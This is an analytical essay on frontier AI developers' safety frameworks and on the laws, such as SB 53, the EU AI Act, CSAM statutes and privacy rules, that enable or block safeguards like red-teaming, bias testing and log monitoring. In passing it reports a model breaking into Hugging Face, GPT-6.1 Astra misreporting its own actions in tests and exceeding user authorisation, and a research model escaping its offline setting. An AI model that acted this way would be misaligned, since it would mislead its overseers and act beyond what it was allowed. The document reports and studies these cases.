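OpenAI has kept a rule against deploying models without sufficient safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, such as by helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

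OpenAI's framework allows substitutes for a missing safeguard. To show it has addressed misuse, OpenAI can argue that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. One of these arguments may be enough for a given route to harm. If the developer in the running example followed OpenAI's rules and lost its logs, it could try to argue instead that its users are vetted and can be trusted. It would also have to reopen its review, because the framework applies to any significant change in deployment conditions that makes the existing safeguards report out of date.

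The chief executive makes the final decision or designates someone to make it, and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations aren't binding, and under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

As an exception, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

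A customer's refusal to accept logging doesn't meet those conditions. If a bank pointed out that a competitor sells a similar model without logs, OpenAI could examine whether that model had crossed the threshold, but its argument would then rest on the competitor's release, not on the bank's objection. The conditions are fairly demanding on paper, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. OpenAI could also reach the same result less conspicuously. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' deployments whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework attaches none of these conditions to that judgment.

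According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite its safety framework because of the breach and evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the safety-case approach. When a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", the company prepares a safety case, and general release can happen only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

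Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, bases its risk thresholds on catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards such an outcome. If a model would "uniquely enable" the outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. The word "uniquely" means this threshold already includes a comparison with other available tools, so Meta doesn't need a separate clause about rivals.

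xAI took a different course in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, with numerical criteria for deployment. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These limits are easy to check, but they measure the model's behaviour on a test and are insensitive to much of what surrounds it. If xAI sold the chemistry-capable model and stopped keeping logs, the score on restricted queries would stay the same while four times as many attempts succeeded.

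| Developer | Trigger | If safeguards are missing | Who decides | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | Report and justify the risk; no automatic stop | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Industry-wide standard doesn't bind Anthropic alone |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | No deployment at High; development also stops at Critical | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | May adjust requirements after a rival's release |
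| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels | No general release without an adequate safety case | Corporate governance body | Adoption may depend on other organisations |
| Meta (February 2025) | Help towards a catastrophic outcome | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk | Leadership team | Critical risk covers only what the model uniquely enables |
| xAI (August 2025) | Scores on restricted queries and honesty | Model fails the deployment criteria | Company staff, with assigned risk owners | Fuller functions for trusted partners and government agencies |

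### Whether the rules bind in practice

OpenAI's rule for Critical models had its first real test in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and that it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements while other work continued. A later Help Net Security report describes significant costs and delays, with many tasks still waiting for more secure environments and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

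On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and discussed the stronger safeguards it needed. Financial Express reports in *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* that OpenAI also judged those safeguards sufficient for release, with limits on access to the model's cybersecurity abilities. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it was still rewriting the document when Astra arrived. The rule clearly slowed the company down, but it did not cause the complete halt that a literal reader might have expected. OpenAI both set the standard and judged that it had met it.

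A developer can also fail to use a safeguard that nobody has blocked. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that bases safeguards on a model's capabilities fails if the developer misjudges those capabilities.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that the company will give up a release. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model misreported its own actions in tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The problem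 arose partly because OpenAI had made the model more persistent on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that benefit against the danger that the model would carry on without permission, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains.

Jain was describing a company alignment standard for which the published framework has no numerical threshold. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the framework's own thresholds would stop a launch. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

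The 11-day training pause in September followed a different incident, in which a research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run, according to Mint. The alert seems to fall under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had introduced in August. If so, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin. The pause went much further than the rule required. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, IT之家 reports.

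Anthropic's record is also mixed. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and failed to design one set of tests to establish the safety buffer its policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy allowed six months between evaluations instead of three and dropped the fixed buffer. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk of weapons misuse. Each revision may have been reasonable, but a company can always comply with rules that it writes, interprets and amends itself.

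*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set quantitative limits on risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite and the events at OpenAI. It also graded only documents, so it can't show whether a company with a vague policy behaves well.

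In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside evaluators access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

### How laws turn promises into duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers' published promises enforceable. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they apply safeguards and review them when deciding whether to deploy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Each fine would be less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the publicity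 of a case may matter more.

SB 53 leaves each developer to set the level of risk at which it must hold a model back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the Californian law, sets a strict rule. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. The document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the scale in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a deployment might no longer hold, and losing permission to use a safeguard would be an obvious one to include.

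A developer can still change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The developer in the running example would break the law if it sold its model to the bank without logs, in violation of its own framework, but it could make the same sale lawfully if it first amended the framework to accept more risk. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so a departure from its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate the statute. Such a departure might still matter in court, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

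In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

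Illinois's SB 315 follows a similar pattern and takes effect at the same time. Its main addition is that large developers must undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). This could be the most useful state provision for blocked safeguards, because an auditor who read a developer's contracts would have a good chance of noticing if it had promised to monitor its users and then exempted its largest customers one contract at a time.

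The EU has the strictest rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risk, which can mean adding safeguards, restricting the model, or withdrawing it from the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

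Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they keep some of the freedom they have in California. But they must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or recall a model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A developer that suddenly accepted more risk after losing a safeguard would have to defend the change to a regulator with these powers.

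### Whether a blocked safeguard is an excuse

Under the EU code, a developer must consider the risk that remains when a safeguard is missing, regardless of why it is missing. If that risk is unacceptable, the developer can look for a substitute or keep the model off the market, but it can't excuse the risk by saying that a customer or another law prevented it from doing more.

In California, too, a contract with a private customer such as a bank generally doesn't release a developer from its published framework. But SB 53 makes an exception for the federal government. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a federal contract prohibited the developer from monitoring an agency's use of a model, the developer could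 argue that California's law no longer required that monitoring. Its argument would be weaker if the contract only made monitoring inconvenient, or if the developer could comply with both the contract and the law by storing the logs on the agency's own servers.

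## What happens when the law restricts a safeguard?

Legislators wrote most of the rules on abuse images, sensitive personal data and private communications before chatbots were common, to protect people from criminals, employers and eavesdroppers. The same rules now restrict what AI developers can do to make their systems safer, some much more than others. In Britain and the United States, a developer that tests whether its model will produce sexual images of children still risks prosecution. In the EU, a developer may use data on people's ethnicity to check a system for racial bias, but only under strict conditions. Privacy law usually lets developers store and read users' conversations to catch misuse, but limits how they do it.

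### Testing for child sexual abuse material

A red team that gets past an image generator's safeguards against child abuse imagery has made an illegal image. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ban in England and Wales extends to photorealistic AI images, which count as "pseudo-photographs". The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that, without lawful tests, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

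Parliament has since passed the amendment on authorised testers that the government announced in November 2025, as section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone yet. It lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, and Parliament has to approve those regulations first. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge a fee for it, and suspend or withdraw it. The minister can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The scheme can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues reported that the government was still setting up the scheme.

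The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator built to produce child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text lists this offence as not yet in force. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The developer's difficulty comes from the older laws on images.

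The United States has no exemption for testers, and its law is harder to apply. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI explains in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material of this kind but not all of it. A wholly synthetic image may be protected speech unless, for example, it is obscene or shows an identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or scientific value. A tester can't settle these questions before running a prompt because the answers depend on the image it produces.

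A company testing a commercial product on its own servers would be unwise to rely on the US constitutional right to possess obscene material in private. A federal district court reaffirmed that right in February 2025, according to *Court Rules that Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). But the court let the prosecution continue on other charges, and the right is based on the privacy of the home.

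Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws on possessing abuse material, as Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports. Federal law still applies to the tester, so the exemption is of little use alone. If a developer is subject to n laws, and Pᵢ is the set of safeguards that law i permits, then the set it may actually use is:

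P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

One prohibition is enough to remove a safeguard from P, however many other laws allow it.

If the law restricts testing a filter rather than using it, the filter may work as well as before, but the developer can no longer show that it does. If a red team makes 3,000 independent and representative attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. Without the test, the true rate might be the same, but the developer couldn't include that limit in its safety case. It also couldn't find the weaknesses that a successful attack would have revealed.

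Developers can look for indirect evidence. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can probably combine them. A developer could therefore test for each ability separately, or remove one of the two kinds of image from the training data. But removal may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model trained after about 94% of the images of children had been removed from its data. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for the combination that researchers can't lawfully test.

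Mai and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers feed random noise through a model and examine its internal activity without producing a picture. This method has identified add-on files that offenders trained specifically to make abuse images. However, it may not tell a mainstream developer whether a determined user can get such an image out of a general-purpose model. For images of adults, researchers have been able to test services directly, which gives a plainer answer than any proxy test. When one team asked 155 face-swap services for nude images, 70% complied.

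A developer can also work through an organisation with legal authority to handle the material, which in the United States means the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Thorn does something similar when it builds detection software. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, told Mithani that waiting for partners' feedback slows the work. He also said that Thorn would do more red-teaming of models if the legal risks were clearer.

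The harm from weak safeguards became obvious in January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent and some countries banned it. In response, Pfefferkorn argued in a *New York Times* article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that current law deters companies from rigorous testing. This is plausible, but the scandal is weak evidence for it because nobody has shown that xAI would have run the tests if the law had allowed them, and the legal barrier is much lower for images of adults.

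Avoiding the test also has legal risks. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for abuse material that users make with it. A developer could therefore be at legal risk whether it tests its model or releases it without testing it.

### Checking for bias with sensitive data

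A developer checking a hiring system for racial bias compares how the system treats applicants from different ethnic groups, so the developer needs to know each applicant's ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions or sexual orientation. It applies to companies based in the EU and to foreign companies that offer services to people there. Explicit consent is one exception, but applicants who agree to disclose their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse. The prohibition does not cover data about sex or age, so a developer can check for sex or age bias more easily.

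Guessing people's ethnicity from surnames or postcodes is a poor way round the prohibition. Suppose two ethnic groups of equal size apply for a job, and the system shortlists 30% of one and 18% of the other. If the developer's guesses are right for 75% of each group, the rates it measures are:

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 18% = 27%

0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 30% = 21%

A gap of 12 percentage points appears as 6 because a quarter of the people in each column belong in the other. The developer might conclude that the system needs no correction. The guesses may not avoid the legal problem either, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can also count as sensitive.

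Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allowed providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the EU widened this exception through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The regulation puts the exception in a new Article 4a and extends it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them as well as those that build them.

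A developer has to meet all of Article 4a's conditions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several of them. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, protect the data with state-of-the-art security, and delete the data after correcting the bias. Evidence like the calculation above could satisfy the first condition, because it shows how much a substitute would hide.

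The scope of the exception was contested. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported limiting such processing to what was strictly necessary, and the negotiators restored that standard in the final agreement. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still going through the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Of the three safeguards, bias testing has the clearest legal route. Article 10 also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it, although the amendments postponed the deadline for the high-risk rules. Without the exception, developers would have had to find biases that they were often not allowed to measure. The exception's conditions still make retesting harder, because a developer that has deleted its sensitive data must collect more to repeat the test after an update,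 and must show again that it needs the data.

### Storing and reading users' conversations

The developer in the running example wants to keep 30 days of logs for monitoring. No EU privacy law forbids this outright, but several laws affect how the developer can do it. The AI Act, as shown in a redline by Osborne Clarke (2026), leaves the GDPR and the EU's directive on private communications in force, so a developer can't answer a privacy complaint just by saying it kept the logs to make its AI safer.

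Under the GDPR, the developer needs a legal basis for keeping personal data. It would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that it has a proper purpose, that the logs are necessary for that purpose, and that users' interests don't outweigh it. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests, and stopping someone from making a chemical weapon is at least as good a purpose. Necessity is harder to show, because the developer has to explain why it needs to keep logs for 30 days instead of 10, and why staff need to read a conversation that software has already checked.

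Sensitive data poses a harder legal problem. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, politics and sex lives, and legitimate interests alone do not justify processing such information. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set. Conversation logs fit that description well. Because Article 4a covers bias and not misuse, a developer would need another exception, such as explicit consent. Read strictly, the ruling could make monitoring depend on the consent of the people it is meant to catch. A developer could refuse service to anyone who didn't agree, but it is disputable whether consent on those terms is freely given.

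In December 2020, the EU's rules on confidential communications began to apply to messaging services such as Facebook Messenger. Faced with the same legal uncertainty, Facebook switched off a working safeguard, its scanning of European users' private messages for known child abuse images, while Google and Microsoft said they would continue scanning. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to April 2026. A chatbot's developer is in a somewhat different position because it is arguably a party to the conversation rather than an eavesdropper, though this argument is weaker if its model works inside someone else's email or messaging service.

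American federal law is more permissive. A party to a communication may generally record it, and users can consent to monitoring when they accept a service's terms. The Stored Communications Act limits who a provider may disclose the contents of communications to, but makes exceptions for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury and for reports of child abuse material. Some states are stricter. California requires the consent of everyone involved in a confidential conversation, and in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) a federal judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed over Google's use of AI to monitor customers' calls to other companies. The plaintiffs argued that Google was an outsider to the calls because it could use them for its own purposes. Developers that sell monitoring as part of another company's product therefore face more legal risk than those that run their own chatbots.

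US law sometimes requires companies to keep data. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, companies that report child abuse material to the National Center have had to preserve the reports for a year, because police had been losing evidence when the earlier, shorter period ran out. Under its own policy, the developer in the running example would delete most conversations after 30 days, but it would have to keep any that led to such a report for much longer.

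Privacy law thus tends to change how developers monitor without forbidding monitoring. The developer can tell users about the logs, have software search them first, show staff only the flagged conversations, and delete the rest on schedule. It then has to check whether the permitted version still works. Suppose a regulator lets the developer keep only three days of logs. Someone who spreads twenty questions over a week will mostly escape detection, and monitoring might miss 45% of the attempts that reach it instead of 25%. In the running example, 20 attempts a year reach that stage, so 9 would succeed, one more than the developer tolerates. The regulator may have balanced privacy and security fairly, but the developer would still need another safeguard or a narrower deployment.

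### When one law requires what another forbids

Sometimes a developer can't comply with every law that applies to it. American courts have dealt with this problem for years in cases about drug labels. State law lets injured patients sue a manufacturer that failed to warn them adequately, while federal law controls what the label may contain. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or "preempts," conflicting state law.

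Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. A Vermont jury found the label's warning inadequate. Wyeth argued that it couldn't have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Federal rules let a brand-name manufacturer add a warning before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. The company could therefore have obeyed both state and federal law.

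The result was different for generic drugs in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Patients who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug sued the manufacturers, claiming that the label's warning was inadequate. Federal law required the generic label to match the brand-name one, but the patients argued that the manufacturers could have asked the FDA to change both. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It held that the test was whether a company could do what state law required without first getting the federal government's permission. The manufacturers could not, so the claims failed.

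*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) addressed whether a manufacturer can be expected to stop selling a drug when it cannot otherwise obey both federal and state law. Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller, sulindac, and suffered a reaction that destroyed most of her skin and left her nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her $21 million. Federal law barred Mutual from changing the drug's composition or label. An appeals court reasoned that Mutual could still have obeyed both laws by not selling sulindac, but the Supreme Court rejected this, again by five to four.

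The majority reasoned that a company can avoid almost any conflict between laws by leaving the market. If leaving counted as compliance, federal law would almost never displace a state rule on the ground that obeying both was impossible. The Court therefore asked what a company could do while it kept selling. In dissent, Justice Breyer argued that obeying both laws wasn't literally impossible, because Mutual could have left the state's market or paid damages as a cost of doing business there.

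Even if the majority was right, it decided only which law governed Bartlett's claim. The Court assumed that Mutual would keep selling sulindac because it needed a starting point to define a conflict between state and federal law. It did not weigh the drug's benefits against its risks or find that the jury was wrong. In 2005, after Bartlett had taken the drug, the FDA recommended more explicit warnings about her condition on the labels of sulindac and similar painkillers. Mutual had not been allowed to add that warning earlier, and leaving it out had not made patients any safer.

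The deployment rule separates these two issues. If federal law forbids a safeguard that state law requires, a court may relieve the developer of the state requirement. But P still lacks the safeguard, and the residual risk R is as high as before the ruling. The developer can still choose not to deploy, even though under *Bartlett* a court may not hold it liable for failing to make that choice.

The FDA had approved sulindac as safe and effective, so Mutual had an independent reason to think that selling it was acceptable. In the United States, no agency makes a similar finding before a company releases a general-purpose AI model, so an AI developer that won a case like *Bartlett* would have even less reason than Mutual to treat the victory as evidence of safety.

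The Supreme Court ruled on warnings again in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026. A Missouri jury had found for John Durnell, who argued that the weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. The Court held, seven to two, that federal pesticide law barred the claim because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without such a warning. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the opinion, and Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch (Holland & Knight, 2026).

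*Durnell* rests on a different legal basis from the three drug cases. The pesticide statute expressly forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, so the Court didn't have to decide whether Monsanto could have obeyed both laws. Lawyers disagree about how far the decision extends. Dechert thinks its reasoning applies to other products with similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics, while *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) treats it mainly as an application of this particular clause. The Court decided who controls the label without holding its own inquiry into whether Roundup causes cancer.

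### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

The Trump administration has argued that some state AI laws conflict with federal law because they force developers to alter truthful outputs. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law displaces such rules. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that Colorado has since revised the act.

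The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, well after the order's 90-day deadline. According to its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a system's outputs away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. The FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", the false statements that models make because of technical limits. It also accepts that a company may avoid deception by clearly telling users what its system aims for.

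That last point weakens the claim that the laws conflict. Suppose a state requires a developer to correct a hiring system that ranks one ethnic group too low. If the developer makes the correction and tells its customers, it may be able to satisfy both the state and the Commission without asking anyone's permission, which would put it in Wyeth's position. A conflict like the one in *Mensing* would arise only if the state required the correction but prevented adequate disclosure, or if no disclosure could cure the deception.

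Whether a correction makes an output less truthful also depends on the case. If the hiring system underestimates how well some applicants would do the job, correcting it makes the ranking more accurate. If the system accurately predicts which applicants a biased manager would have promoted, correcting it lowers its measured accuracy, but employers might have little use for that kind of accuracy. The Commission would have to work out which was happening, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* notes that the Commission has no test to separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

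Critics also dispute the Commission's power to displace state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal exceeds the agency's authority and violates the First Amendment by letting officials judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that obeying a law written to protect consumers is not deceptive. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists the scope of preemption among the open questions. *Durnell* doesn't help the Commission much, since the ban on deceptive practices has no clause like the one in the pesticide statute, and the Commission doesn't approve AI systems as the EPA approves labels.

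DiResta writes in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the proposal was not final by late September. Even a final policy statement would mainly set out the agency's view of the law, and judges would decide whether that view was right.

Congress could displace state laws more directly. A draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026 would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, so states could not have required tests before release. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and that states could still have regulated how people use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI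 laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December.

If Congress only stopped states from requiring a safeguard, developers could still use it voluntarily, so P would stay the same. A company that then stopped correcting its hiring system would be making its own choice, and it would mislead customers if it told them that federal law had forced it to stop. If the Commission's theory succeeded, however, the safeguard itself could become unlawful unless the developer disclosed it.

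A change in the law would not make the hiring system fairer. Applicants whom the system ranked too low would still lose interviews if a court struck down a state's requirement, and a ruling upholding it wouldn't show that the correction worked. The developer would have to measure both the harm to applicants and the effect of the correction, using the kind of data that European law restricts.

### Exemptions, authorised testers and safe harbours

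Lawmakers can make a blocked safeguard available in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to decide that a particular test is acceptable.

| Remedy | Example | Who it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | EU rules on bias testing | Anyone who meets the conditions | Developers may misjudge whether they meet them |
| Authorised testers | UK scheme for abuse-image testing | Organisations that a minister approves | Not yet operating; approval can be slow or withdrawn |
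| Statutory safe harbour | Pfefferkorn's proposal to Congress | Testers within its terms | Congress has not passed it |
| Prosecutors' policy | US policy on security research, 2022 | Good-faith researchers | A later administration can rescind it |

An exemption suits bias testing, because thousands of organisations need it and a regulator can correct most mistakes afterwards. An exemption for abuse-image testing would be more dangerous, because offenders could pose as safety researchers and the tests produce material that nobody should circulate. Prior approval lets the government check a tester's identity, security and care for its staff before testing begins. It also gives an approved developer more certainty than an exemption whose conditions the developer has to interpret. But developers update models often, so an authorisation that took months for each new version would be of little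 use. The UK government has left the details to regulations, which it should at least be able to adjust faster than it could amend an Act.

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute that protects companies from prosecution when they red-team their models for this material. She suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors so that impostors can't claim it. That limit would also exclude independent researchers, who may be more willing than the company to publish unfavorable results. Some of them could work as contractors, but the company would then have some control over what they examine.

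Prosecutors could act faster than Congress. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, and Pfefferkorn suggests a similar public letter for abuse-image testing. Such a letter would not stop state prosecutors, and a new administration could withdraw it, as it could an executive order. The Department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but she doubts that these would work for the whole industry. A developer that relied on any of these measures would have to make deployment conditional on the measure staying in force, and would need a plan for when it ended.

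All of these remedies allow testing without requiring it. The British children's charity NSPCC welcomed the UK scheme but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Requiring the test would be unfair while it is a crime. Once authorisations are available, a developer that releases an untested image generator will no longer be able to blame the law, and the argument for requiring tests will be much stronger.

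## What happens when customers will not accept a safeguard?

Customers can block a lawful, working safeguard by refusing to buy the product that comes with it. Anthropic decided to keep 30 days of logs for its most capable models. In a risk report quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, the company called the logs essential for catching attacks spread over many requests, but predicted that customers would dislike the policy and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

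The policy took effect on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. In August, OpenAI announced it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models. Two weeks later, Anthropic gave eligible customers a temporary exemption while it built a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account.

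Willing attributes the refusals partly to European privacy law. Since that law doesn't forbid such logs outright, contracts and internal rules probably mattered at least as much. Customers told Anthropic that if another company holds their data, they must notify all their clients, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that customers objected to Anthropic's staff doing the review, not to review itself. Unlike Anthropic's staff, their own already had the training and clearance to read privileged legal papers.

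### Zero data retention

With zero data retention, the developer can still filter each exchange as it happens and suspend an account. But it can't link requests over time, has little to investigate after an incident, and has fewer real examples for updating its filters.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic may still keep these customers' flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material. These exceptions preserve evidence only of what a filter has already caught.

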